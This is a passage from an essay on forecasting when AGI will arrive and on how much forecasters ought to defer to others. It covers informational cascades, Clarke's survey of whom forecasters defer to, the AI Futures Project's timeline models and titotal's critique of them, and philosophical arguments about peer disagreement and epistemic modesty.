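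Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe informational cascades, which occur when it is best for someone to follow those before her whatever her own information suggests. They also calculate how often cascades lead to the wrong answer. Suppose people announce one at a time whether AGI will come before or after 2035, both answers are initially equally likely, and each person's private evidence is right 70% of the time. If someone's evidence exactly cancels what she has learned from earlier announcements, she tosses a coin. Once the first two people agree, the third should give the same answer regardless of her own evidence, and so should everyone after her. The group settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, only slightly less often than one person working alone, who is wrong 30% of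 the time. If a hundred people instead voted on their private evidence without seeing one another's answers, the majority would almost always be right.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues review real cases of people following others' choices in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021). Patients have turned down good kidneys for transplant because others ahead in the queue had refused them. In field experiments, financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information, so professional experience evidently doesn't prevent this.

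AGI forecasters usually give a date or a probability, which reveals more than a choice between two options. In principle, a careful reader can then work out what each new forecaster contributed. But Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve herding in rich-information settings*, show that people who treat each earlier opinion as independent can still go wrong, because they give too much weight to whoever spoke first.

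Suppose five equally informed people publish AGI dates one after another. The first person's independent impression is 2030, and everyone else's is 2040. In the third column, each person averages their own impression with all the dates already published, treating those dates as independent. In the last column, each person instead averages their own impression with the impressions behind those dates.

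| Person | Independent impression | Date if they treat earlier dates as independent | Date if they allow for copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Second | 2040 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Third | 2040 | 2035 | 2036.7 |
| Fourth | 2040 | 2035 | 2037.5 |
| Fifth | 2040 | 2035 | 2038 |

None of the five people would have said 2035 on their own, and their impressions average 2038. But four of them give exactly 2035 in the third column, which looks like strong confirmation to someone who sees only those dates. The first person's impression makes up half of every later forecast, and would still make up half of the thousandth if the sequence continued.

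Correcting for this can require surprising weights. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) report a later result of Eyster and Rabin's, that in nearly all settings rational people should imitate others only to a limited extent, and should often do the opposite of imitating. Suppose two people have each seen only the first person's 2030, and each averages it with their own impression of 2040 and publishes 2035. The three published dates now count the first person's impression twice, once in the 2030 and half in each 2035. A fourth person who wants to count all four impressions equally, including her own 2040, has to give each 2035 a weight of one-half, the 2030 a weight of minus one-quarter and her own 2040 a weight of one-quarter, which gives 2037.5. Hardly anyone would think of doing this, and it works only if she knows exactly who had seen what.

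Cascades among careful people are fragile. Everyone can tell that the agreement rests on very little evidence, so a small piece of public news can reverse it. People who overlook the copying become more confident as the agreement grows, so they may respond slowly to news. That would be a worse problem for AGI forecasts, since there is a lot of news.

### Who people said they deferred to in 2022

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke suspected that most people who discuss AI risk had put little effort into forming independent impressions of timelines. He suspected that they were all treating one another's dates as independent when all their knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people." He worried that people would become too sure of their timelines, and that groups who mostly talked to one another would converge without good reason.

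One commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI was about to pass a certain threshold, mostly because smart people they trusted had said so. The commenter asked a couple of those trusted people, who had also heard it from others, and eventually traced the claim to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. AI did pass the threshold about a year later. A copied forecast can be right, but the people who repeated this one gave no more reason to believe it than Hassabis alone did.

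Clarke tested his suspicion with a survey in October 2022, and *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports the results. The survey was open to anyone, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, took part. They ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, and could include themselves. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as the next most common answer. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the overall pattern.

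Several of these experts don't offer separate lines of reasoning. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano with Cotra's brain-computation model because he thought their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who deferred first to Cotra and second to Karnofsky would have given Cotra's model more weight than they realised, because Karnofsky's 2021 summary relied partly on it.

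The number of people who named themselves seems to count against Clarke's suspicion, but it may overstate how many had formed their own views. One commenter suggested that people might not like admitting, even to themselves, that they had no view of their own. Another suspected that some of the people named less often also deferred to those named more often, which would mean there was more deference than the answers showed.

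Clarke warned that the respondents probably weren't representative even of forum users. They only ranked the people they deferred to, so the survey doesn't show how much weight they gave each one. The names are also out of date, since he collected them before ChatGPT's release and two and a half years before *AI 2027*. The results are still useful evidence that a community's timelines can depend heavily on about half a dozen people.

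### One forecast, several times over

A more recent example is Alexander, who mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project in his blog post of June 2026. He had helped members of that group write the scenario *AI 2027*, though he defers to the group's current dates, not the earlier ones in the scenario. The scenario, the group's forecasting model and Alexander's post are mostly one source for the view that AGI will arrive fairly soon, though a reader might count them as three.

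Counting the same source more than once can move her forecast a lot. Suppose she gives equal weight to the AI Futures Project, which for this example puts a 50% chance on AGI by 2032, and to surveyed researchers, who put it at 18%. The average is 34%. She then adds Alexander and a friend who got his view from Alexander's post, both at 50%, and weights all four equally. The average rises to 42%, although she has hardly learned anything new. Copying can also lengthen timelines, for example if she reads three news articles about the AI Impacts survey and counts each as a separate reason to expect AGI in the 2040s.

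Alexander's post contains some information of its own. He prefers Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo's partly because of conversations in which he agreed more with Lifland's view of the world. A reader who trusts his judgement of people and arguments has some reason to share that preference. But part of his caution also comes from other people's opinions. He keeps some probability on AGI after 2045 partly because smart people, such as the team behind *AI as a Normal Technology*, seem to think such late dates are possible. A reader who also consults that team will count its opinion a little more than once.

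The borrowing may even be circular. At the end of the post, Alexander invites readers to submit their own numbers and promises to think hard about anything on which all the smart people disagree with him. This is a sensible way to look for mistakes, but many of those readers will have just seen his dates, so answers close to his shouldn't reassure him much.

### Saying where a forecast came from

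Clarke wants people to say whom they defer to, and how, whenever they give a date. Someone whose median is 2040 might add that she adopts Cotra's timelines because Cotra seems to have thought about them the most, or that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model and hasn't checked its assumptions. He also wants people to ask others how they arrived at their dates. If the five forecasters in the table explained themselves this way, a listener could recover the average of 2038.

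Reporting an independent impression alongside the adjusted forecast also avoids a conflict in Banerjee's example. If the second diner had followed her own tip, the third would have learned that it favoured B, and everyone after her would have gone to the better restaurant. But she would have had to eat at the restaurant she thought slightly less likely to be good. Banerjee shows that a group might agree in advance to stop its first few members from seeing what the others chose. A forecaster can plan around her adjusted date and still publish her independent impression with it.

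Publishing the evidence behind a date is better still. In the 2021 review's basic model, people who see their predecessors' evidence eventually settle on the right answer, but if they see only their predecessors' choices, their accuracy stops improving. A reader who knows that a 2031 forecast depends on METR's trend continuing can check whether she has already counted that trend, which she can't do if she has only the date and the words "independent impression".

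People are also bad at telling which of their beliefs are independent. Clarke admits that the boundary is vague, since nobody has settled how much effort a person must put into examining an argument before the conclusion counts as their own. His respondents may have drawn the line in different places. One commenter on his proposal says the two kinds of view "bleed into each other over time." An engineer who has spent two years discussing AI with colleagues who expect AGI by 2030 may honestly report 2031 as her independent impression because she has examined the arguments, even though her colleagues chose most of the ones she heard.

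Shared omissions are even harder to notice. Another commenter describes "anti-deference", in which people reject a view because of who holds it. If a well-known critic such as Gary Marcus says that deep learning can't lead to AGI, people who don't take him seriously may become more confident that AGI is near. The commenter adds that a community can ignore whole fields that might be relevant to timelines, such as cognitive science or the history of technology. Its members could then publish all their impressions, sources and reasons and still all be wrong because none of them had read the relevant work.

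## Why some forecasters prefer to reason from the evidence themselves

A forecaster who can't tell how much of the experts' agreement is copied could set their dates aside and work from the evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project argues for this in the post that introduced its December 2025 model. It considers trusting the experts as one of several ways to forecast AGI, but objects that they are nowhere near a consensus and that most of them don't seem to have thought much about the question. As evidence, it cites the large framing effects in the 2023 survey of researchers. It concludes that making its own forecast is important.

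### What follows from expert disagreement

The argument is a good reason for a forecaster to work through the evidence herself, but a weaker reason to trust her result. Suppose five teams build timeline models from public evidence and get medians of 2028, 2031, 2036, 2045 and 2060. The standard deviation of these dates is about 13 years, which reflects how hard the question is. If the forecaster builds a sixth model by similar methods and gets 2032, she should expect to be wrong by something like 13 years too, unless she has a reason to think she is better at this than the other five teams.

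The complaint that most experts haven't thought deeply about AGI timelines is more useful, because it applies to some experts more than others. Kokotajlo and Lifland have worked on the question for years, while a computer vision researcher may have thought about it for a few minutes during a survey. They can reasonably give that researcher's date little weight. The same complaint doesn't justify dismissing Toby Ord's median of 2038, because he has studied the question at length.

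The complaint also applies to most readers of the post. Someone who has spent a weekend on AGI timelines is in much the same position as the survey respondents. By the group's own reasoning, she might do better to defer to people who have studied the subject, possibly including the AI Futures Project, than to trust her own forecast.

The group still gives expert opinion some weight. Kokotajlo writes in the same post that it is appropriate to build a detailed model only after answering some simpler questions, such as whether serious experts take AGI seriously. So expert opinion helps him decide whether AGI is worth modelling, but not when it will arrive. The group's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* also lists expert surveys and the views of company employees among its reasons for making plans that would still work if AGI came soon.

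### How Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the model's dates

With Lifland's inputs, the December model gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder, but his own median was mid-2032. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, a much larger shift than the one he made to the median.

According to the AI Futures Project, his main reason was that the model probably had limitations and mistakes that nobody had found. He had also moved the previous model's date later, and now thought his date looked more accurate than the model's. He made a smaller allowance for unknown errors this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also expected shortages of training data, which the model didn't include, to slow progress a bit.

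Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that the automated coder was no more than five years away. The model's forecast differed from his intuitions, but he mostly accepted it, keeping its median and widening the distribution. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

Neither of them cited the dates of surveyed researchers, prediction markets or company leaders as a reason for these adjustments. But Kokotajlo did defer to other people in August 2026, over one of the inputs to a new version of the model. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduces a simple way to forecast the automated coder from how much AI speeds up programmers at AGI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, and that the automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast. The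 method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so it has to grow from 1 to 19:

months to automated coder = log₂(19) × doubling time ≈ 4.2 × doubling time

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. Under the simple method, deferring on this one number lengthened his timeline to the automated coder from about 15 months to about 21, or from late 2027 to spring 2028. Because he deferred, anyone who averages his forecast with Lifland's or Greenblatt's will count part of their opinion twice.

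The same update describes two other methods, based on task length and on company revenue. All three gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. The agreement is more impressive because he chose the inputs without calculating where they would lead. But he chose them all with one general picture of AI progress in mind, so the methods are less independent than three people's estimates would be. The update says its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed.

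### Correcting a model without deferring

A forecaster can allow for errors in her model without knowing anyone else's date. Let q be the chance that the model is badly wrong. Her probability of AGI by 2032 is then:

P = (1 − q) × (model's probability) + q × (probability if the model is wrong)

Suppose a forecaster's model gives a probability of 60%, and q, the probability that the model is wrong, is 30%. If the model is wrong, she would go back to the 20% she had guessed before building it. Her forecast is therefore 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%.

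This is the same formula as the linear pool, but it includes nobody else's opinion. If she used the surveyed researchers' 18% in place of her own earlier guess, she would get 47% instead of 48%. But if the researchers later moved to 40%, the forecast that used their estimate would rise to 54%, while the one that used her earlier guess would stay at 48%.

Making both corrections can count the same doubt twice. Suppose a forecaster lowers her forecast to 48% because the model might be wrong, and then gives the researchers 30% of the weight because their disagreement suggests the same thing. This lowers her forecast further, to 39%. The second adjustment might be justified if she had another reason to trust the researchers, such as their knowledge of robotics.

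Lifland's allowance for unknown errors made his date for the automated coder later, which is natural because it is easy to leave an obstacle out of a model. But models can also be too pessimistic. In its response to titotal, the AI Futures Project mentions Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a similar model of AI progress, which put transformative AI around 2040. Correcting some of its key inputs moved that date to about 2030. Someone who had pushed Davidson's date later to allow for unknown errors would have moved it the wrong way, at least by the standard of the corrected model.

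Forecasters can also allow for error in both directions. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update with Kokotajlo and Lifland, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%.

A forecaster who uses a model but can't estimate its inputs herself still has to choose whose estimates to trust, just as she would if she were deferring to other people's dates directly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the results of using different people's inputs in an Epoch AI model that estimates how much computing power transformative AI will need. Epoch AI's default inputs, which extend historical trends, give a median of 2036. Inputs from the experts in the 2022 tournament give 2052, and inputs from the superforecasters give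 2065.

### What authority adds once the reasons are known

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more general case for reasoning from the evidence in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. An expert's authority matters because it suggests that the expert has good reasons. Once a listener knows those reasons, she can judge them directly, and the authority adds little. If A is the claim that AGI will arrive by 2032, then:

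P(A | the reasons and the expert's opinion) = P(A | the reasons)

This is exactly true only if she knows all the expert's reasons and judges them perfectly. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can stop relying on authority altogether, partly because a good authority is more likely to know of any opposing evidence.

The better a forecaster can judge an argument herself, the less an expert's opinion of it should change her mind. Suppose she reads an argument that chip shortages will delay AGI, and initially thinks it is as likely to be sound as flawed. After studying it, she decides it is sound. If she is right about such arguments 70% of the time, she should now be 70% confident. She then learns that a specialist, who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers, thinks the argument is flawed. Her confidence should fall to about 21%. If she were right 99% of the time, the specialist's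 opinion should lower her confidence only from 99% to about 92%.

Most people are closer to the first case when they read about chip supply or scaling laws. Yudkowsky's argument therefore helps a forecaster most on the parts of the question she understands best, and she may have good reason to defer on the rest.

People sometimes recommend deference as the "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo complains that this phrase now covers too many methods. It used to mean estimating how likely something is from how often similar things have happened. People now also use it for extending trends, correcting for bias, deferring to experts or crowds, and distrusting conclusions that sound strange. Evidence that one of these methods works doesn't show that the others do, so he wants people to say which method they mean.

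The advice is helpful for AGI because the methods disagree. Extending METR's trend tends to give early dates, while deferring to surveyed researchers gives a date in the 2040s. If someone tells the forecaster to take the outside view, they could mean either method, so she wouldn't know whether to shorten or lengthen her timeline.

Lifland's history shows what can go wrong when a forecaster reasons more about the people involved than about AI. The AI Futures Project reports that his median date for AGI in 2021 was around 2060. At the time, he generally assumed that people interested in AI were biased towards short timelines, or had become interested because they already expected AGI soon. In July 2022 he moved his median to about 2050, because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. By December 2024 his median was 2032, after an early version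 of the group's model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI also did better than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering.

His suspicion in 2021 had some basis, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. But he could conclude from it only that their dates were probably too early, and he had no good way to estimate by how much. The evidence from benchmarks and models was more specific. It also led him to revise his forecast in both directions, because later versions of the model had brought his median back to 2035 by November 2025.

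Independent work also helps other people, since a field in which everyone defers produces no new evidence and leaves mistakes uncorrected. The AI Futures Project says that very few people try to predict the future of AI in detail, and that the literature will improve only if people contribute to it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland was disappointed that the AI 2027 scenario had led to so little good further work, given how much attention it received. Some people wrote alternative scenarios, but many others focused on whether 2027 was the right year.

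### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis takes almost the opposite view in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argues that in most cases people should give hardly any weight to which view they find most persuasive, and should stay close to what an idealised consensus of experts would say. In his view, they can still work out what they think from the evidence, but they shouldn't favour the answer because it is theirs.

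He argues that experts have usually seen the evidence already. If a forecaster starts with the experts' date and then moves it because of METR's trend, she is probably counting the trend twice, since the better-informed experts took it into account. To justify the move, she would need evidence they lacked or a reason to think they had misjudged the trend.

Lewis is also suspicious of the excuses people give for trusting themselves over experts, such as that the experts are biased, haven't thought carefully, or have overlooked a decisive argument. People who turn out to be wrong give the same excuses. The AI Futures Project's complaint that experts' thinking is shallow is one of these, but it is better supported than most because the group can cite survey answers that changed by decades depending on how the question was worded.

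The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen defend a related idea about disagreements between peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) calls this the equal weight view. Before a person thinks a question through, she can estimate how likely she is to be right if she and a certain colleague disagree about it. If they do disagree, that estimate, which is 50% for a peer, should be her confidence that she is right.

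Elga argues that people should not favour themselves over a peer. Suppose the forecaster and a peer disagree about 100 benchmark predictions, and each time she gives herself a 60% chance of being the one who is right. She would conclude, without checking any results, that she had probably been right in about 60 of the disagreements and was the better forecaster. That conclusion is absurd, so she must have been wrong to favour herself.

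*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Each should become much less confident, even if one of them did the sum correctly. But if one friend's answer were larger than the whole bill, the other could dismiss it, because it would be absurd whoever did the sum. The 69-year gap between the 2023 survey's dates for tasks and occupations gives the forecaster a similar reason to distrust the answers, whether or not she agrees with them.

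Peers are harder to identify on AGI. Elga himself thinks the equal weight view has less force in disputes like the one over abortion, where the two sides also disagree about many related questions, so each can doubt that the other is a peer. AGI forecasters are often in this position, since they may disagree about what benchmarks measure, how much AI speeds up research and whether chip production can keep growing. But a forecaster who dismisses everyone with later dates on these grounds will end up giving weight only to people who think like her.

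One way to choose whom to trust is to look at people's past predictions. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argues that people give Yudkowsky's high estimates of the risk from AI too much weight, partly because his record of dramatic predictions is mixed. Around 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. He was only about 20 then, so the prediction is poor evidence of his judgement today, but someone deciding whether to trust him should at least know about it.

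A good record can also be a reason to defer to people who prefer to reason for themselves. The AI Futures Project says Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 held up well, and that Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These are the group's own descriptions of its staff, and both records mostly cover shorter-range questions than AGI.

The record of a method can be even harder to judge. In its December 2025 post, the AI Futures Project says forecasts based on computing power and the human brain have a surprisingly good record, and cites Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. But in 1988 Moravec chose 2010, which was wrong, and he later changed his date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg both chose dates in the late 2020s, which nobody can check yet, so their forecasts look good mainly to people who already expect AGI soon.

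### Kelly's reply

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the two people were arguing about. Suppose two forecasters have the same evidence, and it supports a 20% chance of AGI by 2032. One says 20%, but the other misreads the evidence and says 80%. According to the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly thinks the original evidence still counts, along with the fact that they disagree, so the forecaster who read it correctly should move less than the one who didn't.

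Splitting the difference between two forecasters is a bigger problem when both are wrong. If one says 70% and the other 90%, the average is 80%, and it would be strange if that became the reasonable answer just because both had erred in the same direction. A forecaster has to go back to the evidence to have a chance of noticing the shared error.

But the forecaster can't tell from her own perspective whether she is the one who read the evidence correctly. Kelly's reply may be right about what she ought to believe but give her little help in working it out. The reply also matters less when the evidence is weak. If METR's results are compatible with AGI in 2029 and in 2045, they don't clearly support any single date, and other people's opinions should count for more.

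Kelly accepts that the independent opinions of enough peers can outweigh the original evidence. But AGI forecasters often don't form their opinions independently, as the cascades among them show, so he would have less reason to defer to a large group who had all read the same few sources.

### Mistakes in the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The model is a good example of how a detailed argument can hide serious mistakes. It extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete to the point where AI becomes a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. It also allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

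One of titotal's main targets was the assumption that the doublings might get faster. In one version of the model, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for an unlimited number of doublings is then:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, AI would within four years be able to do infinitely long tasks, even if today's AI could only do tasks that take a human a nanosecond. titotal fitted this curve and a different one to METR's data. Both curves matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite task length and the other a few months.

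The *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* agrees that people can draw many different lines through the data, but it defends the faster doublings and says the group should have given them more than the 45% weight it originally did. It argues that long tasks mostly require the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a task that takes 1,000 years should need to learn little more to do one that takes 2,000. An AI that was better than humans at tasks of every length would also, by definition, have an infinite task length.

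Titotal was right that the model matched past events poorly when run backwards. This was largely because of a bug in how it calculated the speed-up from AI research. When the group fixed the bug, the match improved a lot for the version with faster doublings but worsened for the version with steady ones. The group admits that the improvement was partly luck, because it hadn't run this test before publishing.

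The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. With Lifland's inputs, fixing these mistakes and a few smaller ones moved the model's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. About nine months of this came directly from titotal's corrections. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

The replacement model of December 2025 moved the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder again. With typical inputs, the most aggressive version of the original model had predicted January 2027, and the new model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project says improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. About two years of the roughly five-year difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it reached superhuman coding, partly because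 the new model fixed the bug that titotal had found.

Someone who adopted the original model's output in April 2025 would have relied on errors that shifted its forecast by more than two years. Lifland avoided part of this problem because he habitually added time for unknown mistakes. It is also unclear how much the original model influenced the group's date. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing the scenario, and that the timelines forecast was mainly an explanation of their reasoning. A model built to explain an existing view is weaker evidence than one whose builders didn't know what answer to expect.

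But critics could find these errors only because the group had published its model and code. A survey respondent who said 2045 may have made a mistake just as large, and nobody will be able to find it. Fixing a bug also doesn't guarantee a better prediction. If a superhuman coder arrives in mid-2028, the original forecast of August 2027 will have been closer than the corrected forecast of November 2029.

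### Independent research and deferential decisions

Many people try to get the benefits of both approaches by reasoning independently when they do research and deferring more when they make decisions. Lewis's position allows this, since a modest person can still investigate a question and report what she finds.

For some decisions, whether a forecaster defers hardly matters. In the response to titotal, Lifland gives the example of going to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI before she graduates might reasonably go anyway. In the invented forecasts used earlier to compare pooling methods, deferring moved the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 from 25% to between 22% and 26%, and few people would change their minds about law school because of that.

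Lifland's example is also a reply to titotal, who thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little support and should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland mostly agrees about the plans, but thinks "extreme uncertainty" could mean very different things. It might mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 1,000 years, or that people should give at least some weight to the short timelines of company staff. Someone who ignores AGI when choosing a career is in effect assuming that it is far away, just as someone who avoids all long commitments is assuming that it may be close.

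The compromise is harder to follow when the decision is about research. Suppose a researcher's own evidence points to AGI in 2030, but after deferring she expects it around 2040, and she has to decide whether to start a ten-year project. If she uses the later date, her own view has no effect on her work, and if everyone in her field does the same, nobody will prepare for the early dates that some of them privately expect. She could use her own date instead, but then she would no longer be deferring when she makes decisions.

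Publishing two forecasts can also confuse readers, who sometimes misread even one. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project had to correct several news articles about its timelines. Some compared the group's earlier most likely year with the new model's median, which exaggerated how much the group had changed its mind. Some also attributed a forecast based on Lifland's inputs to Kokotajlo. Journalists who miss these distinctions are unlikely to notice whether a date includes deference to experts.

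Even a forecast that its authors call all-things-considered may not be the right one to act on. Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the group had previously been unclear about this, and that its supplementary material implied one thing while some of the authors assumed another. Anyone planning a career around these dates has to add an estimate of how long governments might delay AGI, and unless she knows a lot about politics, she will probably have to defer to someone else for that.
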